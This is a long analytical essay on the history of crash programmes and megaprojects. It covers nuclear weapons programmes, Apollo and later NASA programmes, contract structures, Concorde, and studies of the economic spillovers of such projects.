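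South Africa secretly built about half a dozen nuclear weapons in the 1980s, then dismantled them and disclosed the programme in 1993. Lists of nuclear programmes count it as a success, and it was technically one of the most efficient ever, but it looks much less worthwhile given that the government decided it was better off without the weapons.

### Rival explanations for the failures

Many experts credit the slowdown to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. Knox and Squassoni (2021) write that most observers think the treaty played the pivotal role in halting the spread. Hymans objects that export controls and inspections were weak until the 1990s, some 20 years after projects began to falter. Inspectors did not know how large Iraq's programme was until after the Gulf War.

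The Non-Proliferation Treaty could have lowered the success rate by changing which countries tried to build a bomb, even if it didn't obstruct any project. Rich countries with competent bureaucracies, such as Sweden, joined it. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection. The states that still wanted a bomb after 1970 were more often poor, isolated or run by one man. If so, the fall in the success rate from seven in seven to three in ten need not mean that any given country's chances got worse.

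Military force has had mixed results. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and that seems to have ended the project. But its 1981 raid on Iraq turned Saddam's vague intentions into a dedicated programme and gave his scientists a patriotic reason to work on it. Hymans expects assassinating scientists to provoke the same reaction. Sabotage can be quieter. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian equipment in 2010, but it is hard to say how much it delayed a programme that was already late.

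Sanctions probably help explain why Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003, but not why his scientists had made so little progress in the 1970s, before the main sanctions began.

Some programmes may have faltered because their leaders did not want a bomb badly enough. A reviewer of *Unclear Physics* in The New York Review of Books thought that Saddam and Gaddafi were both ambivalent about nuclear weapons and always put the regime first. Hymans replies that leaders lose interest because a programme is going badly, and that France built its bomb in about six years although several of its prime ministers tried to ignore the decision. Matthew Fuhrmann, another political scientist in the 2013 roundtable, accepted the French example but doubted that anyone could explain the speed of the Manhattan Project without mentioning the war.

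Fuhrmann also pointed out that the Soviet Union and China were neopatrimonial states that built bombs quickly. Hymans answered that institutions vary by degree, that rival factions within the Chinese party ran the state differently, and that an exceptional manager can overcome a bad system. These answers are plausible, but they make his theory hard to refute, because any success in a badly run state can be credited to an exceptional manager like Nie. Hymans's narrower claim, that frightened scientists do poor work and hide their problems, has better support.

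### How the count changes the success rate

| What counts as an attempt | Whose count | Attempts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the possibility | Bleek | 31 | 10 | 32% |
| Making any effort | Narang | 29 | 10 | 34% |
| Trying to build a bomb | Narang | 19 | 10 | 53% |
| A dedicated project | Hymans | 17 | 10 | 59% |
| A dedicated project since 1970 | Hymans | 10 | 3 | 30% |
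| Trying to build a bomb in secret | Narang | 10 | 1 | 10% |

All of these figures are defensible. The ten successes hardly change from one researcher to the next, because a bomb is hard to overlook, but deciding which efforts count as failures takes judgement. Hymans leaves out Nazi Germany, Sweden, Switzerland and Taiwan, whose efforts he considers tentative. Adding those four lowers his overall success rate from 59 to 48 percent. The early rate falls from 100 percent to seven in ten, compared with three in 11 later. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 6 percent of the time, so much of the statistical case for a decline depends on leaving those states out.

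Survivorship bias can enter lists of nuclear weapons programmes. Hymans took most of his list from the political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, who had classed Yugoslavia's effort as exploration. He suspects they did so because it failed, and he included it because Tito had directly ordered a bomb. If researchers downgrade programmes because they failed, most of the programmes left on their lists will be successes. Some secret failures may also be missing. Outsiders did not know of Syria's project until 2007, and a government that quietly gives up has little reason to announce it.

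Narang's figures come from MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* (2022), except the count of secret programmes, which comes from Switzer. Narang sorts the 19 serious attempts by strategy. Six large states "sprinted" openly, and all six succeeded. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea succeeded while a great power chose not to stop them. The other ten states hid their work, and only South Africa finished. Narang says that the United States and the Soviet Union were the only countries that really "had Manhattan projects". The sprinters' success rate is less informative than it looks, because the category includes only big countries that could build a bomb on their own and did.

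How abandoned programmes are counted matters most for the period since 1970. Hymans counts every abandonment as a failure, which makes sense when measuring how often governments that start a weapons programme end up with a bomb. An estimate of how often they could have built one if they had kept going should exclude programmes that outsiders cut short. Without South Korea, which stopped under American pressure, Iraq, which lost a war, Syria, which lost its reactor, and Iran, which was still undecided, three of the six remaining programmes succeeded. If Iraq's programme had already collapsed, as Hymans believes, it should be counted, and the result is three in seven.

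## Apollo, the Soviet Moon programme and NASA's later programmes

Apollo came much closer to its official budget than the Manhattan Project did, mainly because the head of NASA had given politicians a figure far above his own staff's estimate. The Soviet Union tried to land a cosmonaut on the Moon in the same years and failed. NASA later ran the Space Shuttle, Constellation and the Space Launch System with many of the same centres and contractors, and it fell short of its promises on all three by much more than it had on Apollo.

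### How James Webb priced the Moon landing

When President Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to pay for a landing by the end of the decade, the United States had 15 minutes of human spaceflight experience. Nobody could estimate the cost with much confidence. Keith Glennan, who ran NASA until that January, had guessed $15 billion. According to a paper for a NASA symposium, quoted by the Australian defence policy site The Strategist, the agency's cost estimators arrived at about $7 billion in 1961, and managers padded this to between $10 billion and $12 billion. James Webb, Glennan's successor, then applied what the paper calls an "administrator's discount" to NASA's ability to predict costs, and within hours he had raised the figure to $20 billion and sent it to Vice President Johnson.

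Other versions differ in the details. In an amateur compilation, *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*, the estimate rises from $10 billion to $13 billion before Webb gives Congress a figure of $20 billion. In *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*, part of a NASA history, Webb was already telling Kennedy in mid-April that the price was above $20 billion, and Kennedy put off his decision. If so, the account of a single stroke of the pen is slightly oversimplified, but every version ends at about $20 billion.

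According to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, Webb worried that the sense of crisis would pass and that Congress would then back out of paying. A high first figure meant fewer requests for more money later. By May 1962, according to NASA, its programme offices had identified costs $425 million above the budget that the White House had sent to Congress. That November, Brainerd Holmes, who ran human spaceflight, wanted to ask for an extra $400 million. Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before* explains that Webb refused because he did not want to put congressional support at risk, and that he also refused to let Holmes take the money from NASA's other programmes.

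Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, used NASA's annual budget submissions to calculate that Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or $309 billion in 2025 dollars. The often-quoted figure of about $20 billion covers only direct costs, such as rockets and spacecraft, and leaves out the launch site, the space centres and their civil servants' salaries. Adding the robotic probes that mapped the Moon and the Gemini programme, in which astronauts practised docking, brings the total to $28 billion.

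| Baseline | Estimate | Overrun, given a final cost of $25.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's cost estimators, 1961 | $7 billion | 269% |
| The same, padded by managers | $10–12 billion | 115–158% |
| Glennan, 1960 | $15 billion | 72% |
| Webb, 1961 | $20 billion | 29% |

Inflation accounts for part of every overrun in the table. Webb's figure also covered only the period to the end of the decade, while Dreier's total includes the later landings, so a like-for-like comparison would put Webb even closer. His estimators, however, were wrong by a factor of almost four. Apollo has a reputation for keeping to its budget because Webb distrusted their number. His $20 billion did not look absurdly high then, since Time magazine reported that some experts expected $40 billion.

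The schedule had a similar margin. In 1962 Webb sent Kennedy cost estimates for several landing dates. Keeping to NASA's internal target of late 1967 would cost $9.9 billion over two budget years, and landing a year earlier would cost $11.6 billion. Webb offered to put the programme on "an all-out crash basis" to meet the earlier date. Kennedy did not accept the offer, so the programme that people now cite as a crash programme was one of the slower options on Webb's list. The landing came in July 1969, about a year and a half after the internal target and five months before Kennedy's public deadline.

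### The fire, the polls and the cancelled missions

Much of the delay followed a fire in January 1967 that killed three astronauts in their capsule during a ground test. NASA stopped crewed flights for 20 months. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the review found that the capsule contained pure oxygen, the wiring was poor, and the crew had no quick way out. The mission controller Gene Kranz told his team afterwards, "We were too gung-ho about the schedule." Even so, the column describes NASA's engineers as conservative. Given two workable technologies, they would choose the better-proven and more expensive one. They also didn't need a scientific breakthrough, which would have been impossible to schedule.

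NASA received about 4.4 percent of federal spending at its peak in 1966, more than ten times its share today. In polls through the 1960s, between 45 and 60 percent of Americans usually said the government was spending too much on space, and a majority thought Apollo was worth its cost only around the time of the first landing. Apollo was open and civilian, as Chessen and Martell say, but this did not make it popular.

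Political support had begun to shrink before anyone reached the Moon. The Cato Institute notes that seven of the ten planned lunar landing missions flew, and one of those had to turn back. NASA cancelled the last three in 1970, when most of the rockets had already been built. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* quotes NASA's 1973 budget proposal, which said that the agency had accomplished Apollo's objectives and needed no further funding for it. Kennedy's goal of a landing and a safe return had indeed been met. He had not said what should come next, and nobody has landed on the Moon since December 1972.

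### The Soviet attempt

Soviet leaders did not order a landing until August 1964, three years after Kennedy's speech, and they always gave the work far less money than Apollo received. They assigned the job to Sergei Korolev, whose bureau had launched the first satellite and the first man in space. He was designing the N1, a rocket almost as tall as the Saturn V that carried the Apollo crews.

Korolev needed powerful engines, but Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine designer and an old enemy, refused to build them for the fuel Korolev wanted. Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau made aircraft engines. Kuznetsov could offer only small ones, so the N1's first stage needed 30 of them, while the Saturn V's had five. Another rival, Vladimir Chelomei, had meanwhile won a separate project to fly cosmonauts around the Moon without landing. Korolev died during an operation in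 January 1966.

NASA built test stands to fire each complete stage of the Saturn V. To save time and money, the Soviet engineers didn't build one for the N1's first stage, so its 30 engines were not fired together until the first launch. The rocket flew four times between February 1969 and November 1972, and each time it failed before the first stage had finished burning. On the second attempt, less than three weeks before Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon, it fell back and destroyed the launch pad. The Soviet government stopped the programme in 1974, when two more rockets were nearly ready.

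The Soviet government then denied that it had ever tried. On the fifth anniversary of Apollo 11, the American newsreader Walter Cronkite told viewers that there had never been a race to the Moon. American intelligence had photographed the N1 on its pad, but the public learned of the programme only in 1989. For 15 years, anyone who looked up crash programmes to land people on the Moon would have counted one success in one attempt, instead of one in two.

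Historians usually blame the Soviet failure to land a cosmonaut on the Moon on the late start, the shortage of money, the feuding designers and the missing test stand. All of these probably mattered, but two programmes are too few to show how much each one did. Soviet designers competed, as Groves's teams had in the Manhattan Project, but they answered to different patrons, and nobody below the top leadership could make Glushko build an engine for Korolev.

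### The Space Shuttle

NASA's next programme, the Shuttle, was a reusable spaceplane meant to make spaceflight cheap. In the early 1970s its planners counted on about 50 flights a year. According to *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*, a contractor's study of May 1971 used a cost of $5 million a launch, or about $27 million in 2010 dollars. By January 1977 President Carter's transition team was using $13 million, or about $50 million in 2010 dollars.

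The Shuttle flew 135 times in 30 years, an average of four or five flights a year and never more than nine. The policy researchers Roger Pielke and Radford Byerly later calculated that a flight cost about $1.2 billion on average over the operating years, in 2010 dollars. That is 24 times the 1977 figure and about 45 times the 1971 figure. Two of the flights killed everyone on board, 14 people in all.

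Development went fairly well by comparison, finishing about three years late and about 30 percent over budget after adjusting for inflation. Most of the disappointment was a benefit shortfall, meaning that the finished vehicle delivered much less than NASA had forecast. The low flight rate also explains much of the cost per flight, because NASA had to pay thousands of technicians and engineers whether or not anything flew. Suppose the system costs $4 billion a year to maintain and each flight adds $200 million. The average cost per flight is then $280 million at 50 flights a year and $1 billion at five.

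NASA's compromises over money made 50 flights unlikely. The agency had wanted a fully reusable vehicle, but the White House budget office would pay only about half the development cost. NASA settled for a throwaway fuel tank and solid-fuel boosters that crews had to recover from the sea and rebuild. This design cost less to develop but more to fly. The agency also needed the support of the Air Force, which wanted a large cargo bay and the ability to glide far to either side during descent. This required bigger wings and more of the fragile heat-shield tiles, which technicians had to inspect by hand after every flight. After the Challenger disaster in 1986, the Air Force went back to ordinary rockets for most of its satellites.

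NASA could not easily admit any of this early on, because the economic case for the Shuttle depended on frequent flights. The commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that pressure to reach 24 flights a year had contributed to it.

### Constellation

In January 2004, after the loss of a second Shuttle, President George W. Bush told NASA to retire the remaining Shuttles and return astronauts to the Moon by 2020. The resulting programme, Constellation, had two new rockets, Ares I and Ares V, a capsule called Orion, and a lander. NASA promoted it as "Apollo on steroids". It had 16 years to land astronauts on the Moon, twice as long as Apollo took, but much less money per year.

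In 2009 President Obama asked a committee under Norman Augustine, a former head of the aerospace company Lockheed Martin, to review the Constellation programme. The committee concluded that human spaceflight was on an unsustainable path because its goals did not match its funding. Ares I and Orion, which NASA had planned for about 2015, would probably not carry a crew before 2017. Their first destination was the International Space Station, but NASA's budget was based on abandoning the station at the end of 2015. Ares V would not be ready until the late 2020s, and there would be no money for a lander until well into the 2030s. The committee thought that any worthwhile exploration programme would need about $3 billion more a year.

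Obama cancelled Constellation in 2010, after NASA had spent about $9 billion on it. NASA kept Orion and a $234 million launch tower it had built for Ares I. By January 2020 it had spent another $693 million adapting the tower for a different rocket.

### The Space Launch System, Orion and Artemis

Congress wrote a different rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), into law within months of Constellation's end. The law required NASA to reuse existing contracts, workers and Shuttle parts wherever practicable. According to SpaceRef, Congress wanted a first flight by 2016. NASA set a date of December 2017, and the rocket first flew in November 2022, carrying an uncrewed Orion spacecraft.

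In *Keeping Our Sights on Mars*, his testimony to Congress as NASA's inspector general, Martin (2022) estimated that each of the first four Artemis launches would cost $4.1 billion. His successor, Scott (2024), raised this to at least $4.2 billion in *Key Challenges Facing NASA’s Artemis Campaign* and added that the figure excluded $42 billion that NASA had already spent developing the rocket, the capsule and their ground equipment. Dividing that sum among the four flights would bring the cost of each to nearly $15 billion.

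NASA's choice of baseline often hid these overruns. Martin reported that in 2017 NASA removed almost $1 billion of costs from the SLS budget it had promised Congress but did not lower the total, which made later increases look smaller. NASA set Orion's baseline in 2015, nine years after work on the capsule began. Even against that baseline, Orion finished three years late and about $3.5 billion over its $6.8 billion development budget, according to *NASA* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

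Artemis, NASA's current programme to return people to the lunar surface, has working hardware. In April 2026 the Artemis II mission flew four astronauts around the Moon in an Orion spacecraft and brought them home safely. In 2019 the White House had moved the programme's first landing forward from 2028 to 2024, but the date has since slipped back to 2028. NASA decided in February 2026 that Artemis III, which it had planned as the landing, would instead practise docking with commercial landers in Earth orbit. NASA now plans to make the landing with Artemis IV in early 2028.

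In October 2026 NASA officials said Artemis III was on track for the middle of 2027 (Aerospace America, *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III*, 2026), but they had not announced a firm date (Wall, *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight*, 2026). They had also not chosen between the landers SpaceX and Blue Origin are building, and CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reported that they would wait for tests to show which was better.

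The new plan also ended or redirected four expensive projects. Three were for a more powerful version of the SLS: an upper stage, an adapter to join it to the capsule, and a second launch tower. The fourth was a living module for Gateway, a small space station that NASA had planned to put in lunar orbit. *NASA’s Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026), a report by the agency's inspector general, compares the projects' original contracts with their state when NASA stopped them and projects when the contractors would have delivered.

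| System | Contractor | Original value | Value when stopped | Original delivery | Projected delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper stage | Boeing | $962 million | About $2 billion | March 2021 | November 2028 |
| Adapter | Dynetics | $131 million | $353 million | August 2021 | May 2030 |
| Launch tower | Bechtel | $383 million | $1.6 billion | March 2023 | December 2026 |
| Gateway module | Northrop Grumman | $1.3 billion | $1.9 billion | May 2025 | July 2031 |

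NASA wanted the Gateway module ready to launch in November 2024, although its own analyses gave this less than a 1 percent chance. Two years later the date had moved to October 2025, and independent reviewers put the chance at zero. They suspected that the impossible dates were pushing engineers into poor decisions.

It would be unfair to hold Artemis to Apollo's speed, because Artemis is a megaproject pursuing a crash programme's goal on an ordinary budget. The Planetary Society's *Artemis vs. Apollo* puts Apollo's cost up to its first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars, and Artemis's projected spending from 2017 to a landing in 2028 at roughly $105 billion. The Artemis figure leaves out more than a decade of earlier work on Orion, but the gap is still large.

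### Why the later programmes went worse

NASA pays for most of the SLS and Orion under cost-plus contracts, in which the government reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee. Companies often refuse other terms for work that nobody has done before. But the arrangement leaves NASA paying when a contractor misjudges the job, as Bechtel did with the launch tower. In 2022 auditors attributed more than 70 percent of the tower's expected cost increase to Bechtel's performance. NASA had made things worse by ordering the tower before engineers had settled the design of the upper stage it would serve.

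NASA's main means of pressure was the award fee, a bonus that officials can withhold for bad work. The bonuses in the original tower contract totalled at most $23 million, while the contract grew by about $1.2 billion, so losing all of them would hardly have hurt the contractor. Officials were also reluctant to withhold them. Martin found that Lockheed Martin collected nearly all the available award fees on Orion over nine years of delays and rising costs. One clause let the company earn back, at the end, fees it had failed to earn earlier.

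Politicians protect such programmes from cancellation because they provide jobs. Between 2012 and 2022 NASA committed about $40 billion to 860 Artemis contractors across the country, and critics call the SLS the "Senate Launch System". In 2025 the White House proposed to cancel Gateway and to retire the SLS and Orion after their third flight together. Congress responded by voting several billion dollars to continue them.

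Apollo weakens these explanations because it succeeded with the same features. NASA also used mostly cost-plus contracts in the 1960s, and politicians made sure that the work went to many states. So neither practice is enough to make a programme fail. Similarly, Iraq's programme failed despite having top priority and a powerful manager.

The Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, attributes the difference to the timing of the money. Apollo's spending peaked three years before the first landing, while engineers were still solving the hard problems. Later programmes had flatter budgets, so managers postponed problems and kept paying everyone in the meantime. For example, a seven-month delay to Orion's crewed launch, to April 2026, added $261 million to the cost, or about $37 million a month.

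A group that wants more money for space would be likely to reach this conclusion, and early funding would not have helped Bechtel estimate the weight of a tower. Still, the timing of funding fits the record from the Shuttle onwards better than the contract terms do.

The New Atlantis' *Getting Over 'Apolloism'* (2016) blames an ideology among space policymakers that the only way to succeed is to repeat what worked in the 1960s, this time with a more distant target and far more time to reach it. This is survivorship bias within NASA, the agency that ran Apollo. Bush's planners copied Apollo's large rocket, capsule and destination, but could not copy the rivalry with the Soviet Union that had persuaded Congress to fund it.

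### Whether the programmes kept skills alive

Defenders of the SLS and Orion argue that a country that stops building such machines loses the skills to build them. Some evidence supports this. After the last Shuttle landed in 2011, NASA had to buy seats on Russian capsules for nine years. Scott estimates that restarting production of the Shuttle's main engine for the SLS will cost about $2.3 billion in overheads and other expenses, before any saving on the engines themselves. The defence also applies to the Shuttle, whose crews repaired the Hubble Space Telescope and assembled much of the International Space Station.

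But paying for a workforce does not guarantee a skilled one. Exterra JSC's *NASA OIG Critical of Boeing in New Report* covers a 2024 audit of the SLS upper stage, in which the inspector general found that Boeing did not have enough trained and experienced aerospace workers ten years into the project. The argument would also justify almost any programme at almost any price. Testing it requires an estimate of what it would cost to employ the same people on something more useful, which its defenders rarely give. NASA cut nearly 22 percent of its civil servants in 2025, then announced a few months later that it would hire again to fill gaps in skills.

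A better defence of NASA is that most of its projects do not overrun like this. GAO reviewed 18 projects in development and found that only three had reported cost overruns in the past year. Two Artemis projects, Orion and the upgraded SLS, accounted for about 98 percent of the total overrun. A probe to study the edge of the solar system launched three months early and under budget. NASA can evidently estimate and manage projects of ordinary size, and has most trouble with the large, politically important ones that people call moonshots.

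### Commercial cargo

In 2006 NASA tried offering companies fixed sums for reaching agreed milestones, such as a finished design or a test flight, because it needed a way to supply the space station after the Shuttle's retirement. The companies had to invest their own money and cover any overruns. In return they owned what they built and could sell it to others. SpaceX received $396 million and Orbital Sciences $288 million.

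Both delivered. SpaceX used that money and its own to develop the Dragon cargo capsule and the Falcon 9 rocket. The rocket cost about $300 million to develop, on top of $90 million for a smaller predecessor. NASA checked these figures, then used its standard cost model to estimate what the Falcon 9 would have cost if the agency had developed it in the usual way. The estimate was about $4 billion, or about $1.7 billion assuming a more commercial approach.

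Carrying a kilogram to the station then cost NASA about $89,000 with SpaceX and $135,000 with Orbital, compared with about $272,000 on the Shuttle, in 2017 dollars. The Shuttle also carried a crew and large pieces of the station, so this comparison favours the two companies and is weaker evidence than the development figures.

Both companies reached the station about three years later than planned, and each lost a cargo ship on the way to orbit, Orbital in 2014 and SpaceX in 2015. Orbital's rocket used refurbished engines that Kuznetsov's bureau had built for an improved N1 and then stored for decades. One of these engines exploded shortly after launch.

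People who want the government to buy everything this way tend to cite Dragon, which invites the same objection as citing Apollo, that the example was chosen because it succeeded. A third company, Rocketplane Kistler, dropped out of the cargo programme in 2007 because it could not raise its share of the money. A few years earlier, NASA had spent over $900 million on the X-33, a prototype spaceplane whose costs it shared with Lockheed Martin, and cancelled it before it flew. When NASA began using fixed-price contracts to fly astronauts, it hired two companies. SpaceX's capsule has carried crews since 2020 and had flown 12 missions to and from the station by September 2026, according to NASA OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026). Boeing's Starliner still lacks NASA's approval for regular flights after three tests, and Boeing has lost about $2 billion on it. NASA could still reach the station because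 it had also hired SpaceX.

The Artemis landers are also under fixed-price contracts. Exterra JSC's *Auditors Flag Cost Overruns, Safety Gaps in NASA’s Moon Lander Programs* reports that auditors found this had controlled their cost, but SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* describes SpaceX's lander as well behind schedule. A fixed price makes the contractor pay for delays but does not necessarily speed up delivery.

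Fixed-price contracting also works best when the buyer knows what it wants and the seller expects other customers. Satellite operators were waiting for the Falcon 9, whereas Scott found that other potential users had declined the SLS because cheaper rockets existed. NASA tried a fixed price for the Gateway module in 2021 but switched to cost-plus three years later, saying that a development project was too difficult to run at a fixed price. The terms of a contract determine who pays for delays, so it is not enough for Kuiken to say that an AGI project would work through contracts with industry.

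## Concorde and the claimed side benefits of prestige projects

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France built together, worked. It carried paying passengers from 1976 to 2003 and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. But it cost far more than the two governments had planned, and only their own state airlines bought it. Defenders of such projects, including Apollo, often argue that they benefit the country indirectly, through new technology, skills and prestige.

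### A treaty with no way out

When Britain and France signed the Concorde treaty in November 1962, officials expected development to cost £150–170 million. Each aircraft would cost about £6 million, according to San José State University, while a Boeing 707 cost £2 million and carried more people. The treaty had no clause allowing either country to withdraw. The British thought this was clever because they suspected the French might back out.

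Britain's Labour government, elected in October 1964, tried to leave the Concorde project but feared that France would sue for damages. Roy Jenkins, the aviation minister, also warned the Cabinet that the British Aircraft Corporation could not survive losing both Concorde and a military jet that ministers wanted to cancel. By 1973 the development cost had reached £1,065 million, and it rose further before the aircraft entered service. Inflation explained about a third of the increase, but even without it the cost was nearly five times the original estimate.

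Few officials expected Concorde to make money, as Kelsey (2023) shows from government files in *When Missions Fail*. In 1962 the Treasury already thought that overruns were certain and that the aircraft could not compete with ordinary jets. In 1970 officials at the Ministry of Technology told their minister that it was "not an economic project" and that cancelling it would save about £150 million. The minister told the Cabinet that it was too early to judge. A year later Lord Rothschild, who ran a new policy unit for the Cabinet, called Concorde a commercial disaster that should never have been started. He recommended continuing anyway because Britain was negotiating to join the European Economic Community and did not want to annoy the French.

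In the mid-1960s planners assumed that the factories would build 150 Concordes, at three a month. By the end of 1973 even the manufacturers expected to sell only about 40 of the existing design. They asked for another £150 million to develop a quieter version with a longer range, which they said would sell at least 130. Officials did not believe them and recommended stopping at 14, which is how many entered airline service. British Airways and Air France took seven each, for less than the aircraft had cost to build.

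Low sales raised the development cost per aircraft more than the overrun did. At the original estimate and 150 sales, development would have cost about £1 million per aircraft. With the 1973 figure and 14 aircraft, it came to £76 million each. The total cost had risen six- or sevenfold, while sales were less than a tenth of what planners had assumed.

### Henderson's verdict

David Henderson had been chief economist at the Ministry of Aviation in the 1960s. In 1977 he published a cost-benefit analysis of Concorde and the Advanced Gas-cooled Reactor (AGR), a British design for nuclear power stations. He called them two of the three worst civil investment decisions in the history of mankind. He estimated that together they had lost £4.4 billion in 1975 prices (about £33 billion in 2023 prices), which was 12 or 13 times what all British universities then spent on research in a year.

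Henderson blamed the state's own engineers, who had too much influence over the advice ministers received, and a civil service culture in which departments kept their doubts to themselves. Kelsey mostly agrees, but objects to Henderson's claim that the government learned nothing. Officials cut Concorde back to the bare minimum, and Britain never started another project like it. By 1970, ministers themselves were also misleading the Cabinet, against their officials' advice.

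The Atomic Energy Authority, which promoted the AGR, had finished the world's first full-scale nuclear power station in 1956, on time and within budget. The first AGR station wasn't ready until 1983, 13 years late, and its inflation-adjusted cost more than doubled. No foreign country ever bought an AGR. Kelsey points out that the Authority had many of the features that NASA's admirers praise, including lavish funding, independence and an inspiring goal. He thinks the difference was the opponent. The United States, which in 1960 accounted for 69 percent of the world's research and development, was racing the Soviet Union, while Britain was trying to beat the United States. This is a good reason for a medium-sized country not to copy Apollo, although it can't explain why no other airline wanted Concorde when no American supersonic airliner was on sale.

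People can also exaggerate failure in hindsight. In Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme*, the writer suspects that Henderson's article left the Treasury with a "morbid fear" of white elephants, and that this fear now keeps Britain from building useful things. Someone who judged the post-war British state only by Concorde and the AGR would miss the roads and power lines that Kelsey says it built well.

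### The American supersonic airliner

President Kennedy announced an American supersonic airliner in June 1963, partly in response to Concorde. Boeing won the contract with a larger, faster design than Concorde's. Congress stopped paying for the project in March 1971, after the government had spent roughly $1 billion and before Boeing had finished a prototype. Opponents worried about noise, pollution and whether the aircraft could ever make a profit.

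Kelsey thinks it was easier for a country that had just landed on the Moon to give up a prestige project. In Britain, the minister Tony Benn was still telling the Cabinet in 1974 that Concorde was the only British product "supremely better than anything else on offer in the world". A simpler explanation is that Congress voted on the money every year and had no treaty partner to compensate.

The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, first flew two months before Concorde but made only 55 passenger flights. Of the three programmes to build a supersonic airliner, two produced one that flew, and none came close to recovering its cost. The American programme probably did best because it was the first to stop.

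### Gross and net benefits

British Airways eventually made an operating profit on Concorde, but it had not paid to develop the aircraft. Claims about spillovers, the benefits a project brings to people or industries outside its stated purpose, often leave out costs in a similar way. The gross benefit is everything useful that came out of a project, and the net benefit is what remains after subtracting what the same engineers and money would have produced elsewhere.

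Suppose a government spends $10 billion on a Moon rocket, and other industries gain $4 billion from inventions made along the way. The rocket's supporters can truthfully advertise the $4 billion. But if the same people and money would have produced $13 billion in benefits from ordinary industrial research, the rocket has left the country $9 billion worse off, counting only its side benefits. The rocket was worth building only if reaching the Moon is itself worth more than $9 billion.

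A project's side benefits count in full only if its engineers would otherwise have had no work, and supporters of a threatened project usually talk as though this were the case. British officials doubted it in 1970, pointing out that other employers had often quickly taken on skilled workers after earlier cancellations, and that people released from Concorde might do more for exports in other industries. That December the Cabinet cancelled the BAC 3-11, an ordinary wide-bodied jet, partly because Britain could not afford both it and Concorde. Ministers accepted that the 3-11 would have been good for the aircraft industry. An estimate of Concorde's side benefits should therefore subtract whatever the 3-11 would have brought.

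There is little evidence that Concorde's gross spillovers were large either. Kelsey describes a 1971 British study that surveyed the companies supplying parts for Concorde and for a new high-speed train. Most of the Concorde suppliers were doing fairly routine work. The researchers concluded that the evidence for spin-offs was too weak to justify large projects.

### NASA's estimates from the 1970s

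As its budget shrank after the Moon landings, NASA sponsored several studies of its economic value. Hertzfeld reviewed the main ones in the 1980s in *Measuring the Economic Impact of Federal Research and Development Investment*.

| Study | What the researchers did | Return they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Midwest Research Institute, 1971 | Assumed that NASA's research paid as well as all other American research | $7 for every $1 |
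| Mathematica, 1975 | Valued NASA's part in four successful technologies | $7 billion over ten years |
| Chase Econometrics, 1976 | Related NASA's research spending to national productivity | 43 percent a year |
| Mathtech, 1977 | Valued nine of the more successful inventions that NASA passed to industry | From $3 to $340 for every $1 |

The Midwest study assumed that NASA's research was no better or worse than anyone else's, so it could not test whether that was true. Mathematica more sensibly asked how much sooner products such as integrated circuits had arrived because NASA wanted them. But Mathematica did not estimate costs, and Mathtech counted only the cost of passing inventions to industry, not of making them. Hertzfeld complains that such studies usually select only the "winners", which is survivorship bias applied to inventions instead of whole programmes.

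The most striking claims came from the Chase study, *The Economic Impact of NASA R&D Spending* (Evans, 1976). Evans took the growth of the economy's productive capacity from 1960 to 1974, subtracted the part that extra labour and capital could explain, and treated the rest as technological progress. He then used regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity moves with several others, to relate that progress to NASA's research spending, other research spending, the mix of industries and the amount of spare capacity. He calculated from this that spending an extra $1 billion a year on NASA research from 1975, in 1958 dollars, would make the economy $23 billion larger by 1984.

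In Chase's equation, a dollar of NASA research did nearly six times as much for technological progress as a dollar of other research. It is hard to see why this would be true. He probably got this result because he had only 15 years of data and a lot of freedom in how to use them. According to Hertzfeld, Chase tried about 60 versions of the equation and kept the one that looked best. If there were no real effect, about three of 60 unrelated equations would pass the usual test of significance by luck. Chase's versions were related, so the exact number does not apply, but picking the best of them carries the same risk of a chance result.

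Senator William Proxmire, who had led the fight against the American supersonic airliner, asked Congress's auditors to check the study. GAO's *NASA Report May Overstate the Economic Benefits of Research and Development Spending* (1977) accepted the study as useful exploratory work but found that Chase had not convincingly shown that the benefits were so large. In 1980 Chase repeated the study for NASA with corrected data covering more years, and the estimated effect of NASA's research was not statistically different from zero.

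The Bureau of Labor Statistics also looked for an effect in 52 industries and found a positive one in three, a negative one in 33 and nothing clear in the other 16. These results don't prove that NASA's spending had no return. NASA's research budget was about 0.25 percent of the economy, which is less than the error in measuring the economy's size, so Hertzfeld thinks this method probably can't settle the question.

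### Comparing places instead of years

Economists later tried comparing places that received a lot of the money with places that received little. But NASA chose its contractors because they were already good, so their towns might have prospered anyway. Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley therefore identified the places that the space race was bound to favour without relying on NASA's choices. They used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list what a space programme needed, then searched American patents from before 1958 to see which industries in which counties had already been working on those things. They followed manufacturing in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992.

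Employment and capital grew by 35 to 50 percent more in the favoured industries than in others. But other industries in the same counties did not benefit, nor did neighbouring counties, and the favoured firms grew larger without becoming much more productive. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) call the economic effects "only modest" and estimate that each extra dollar of NASA spending added about 30 cents to local output. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, compares this with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general.

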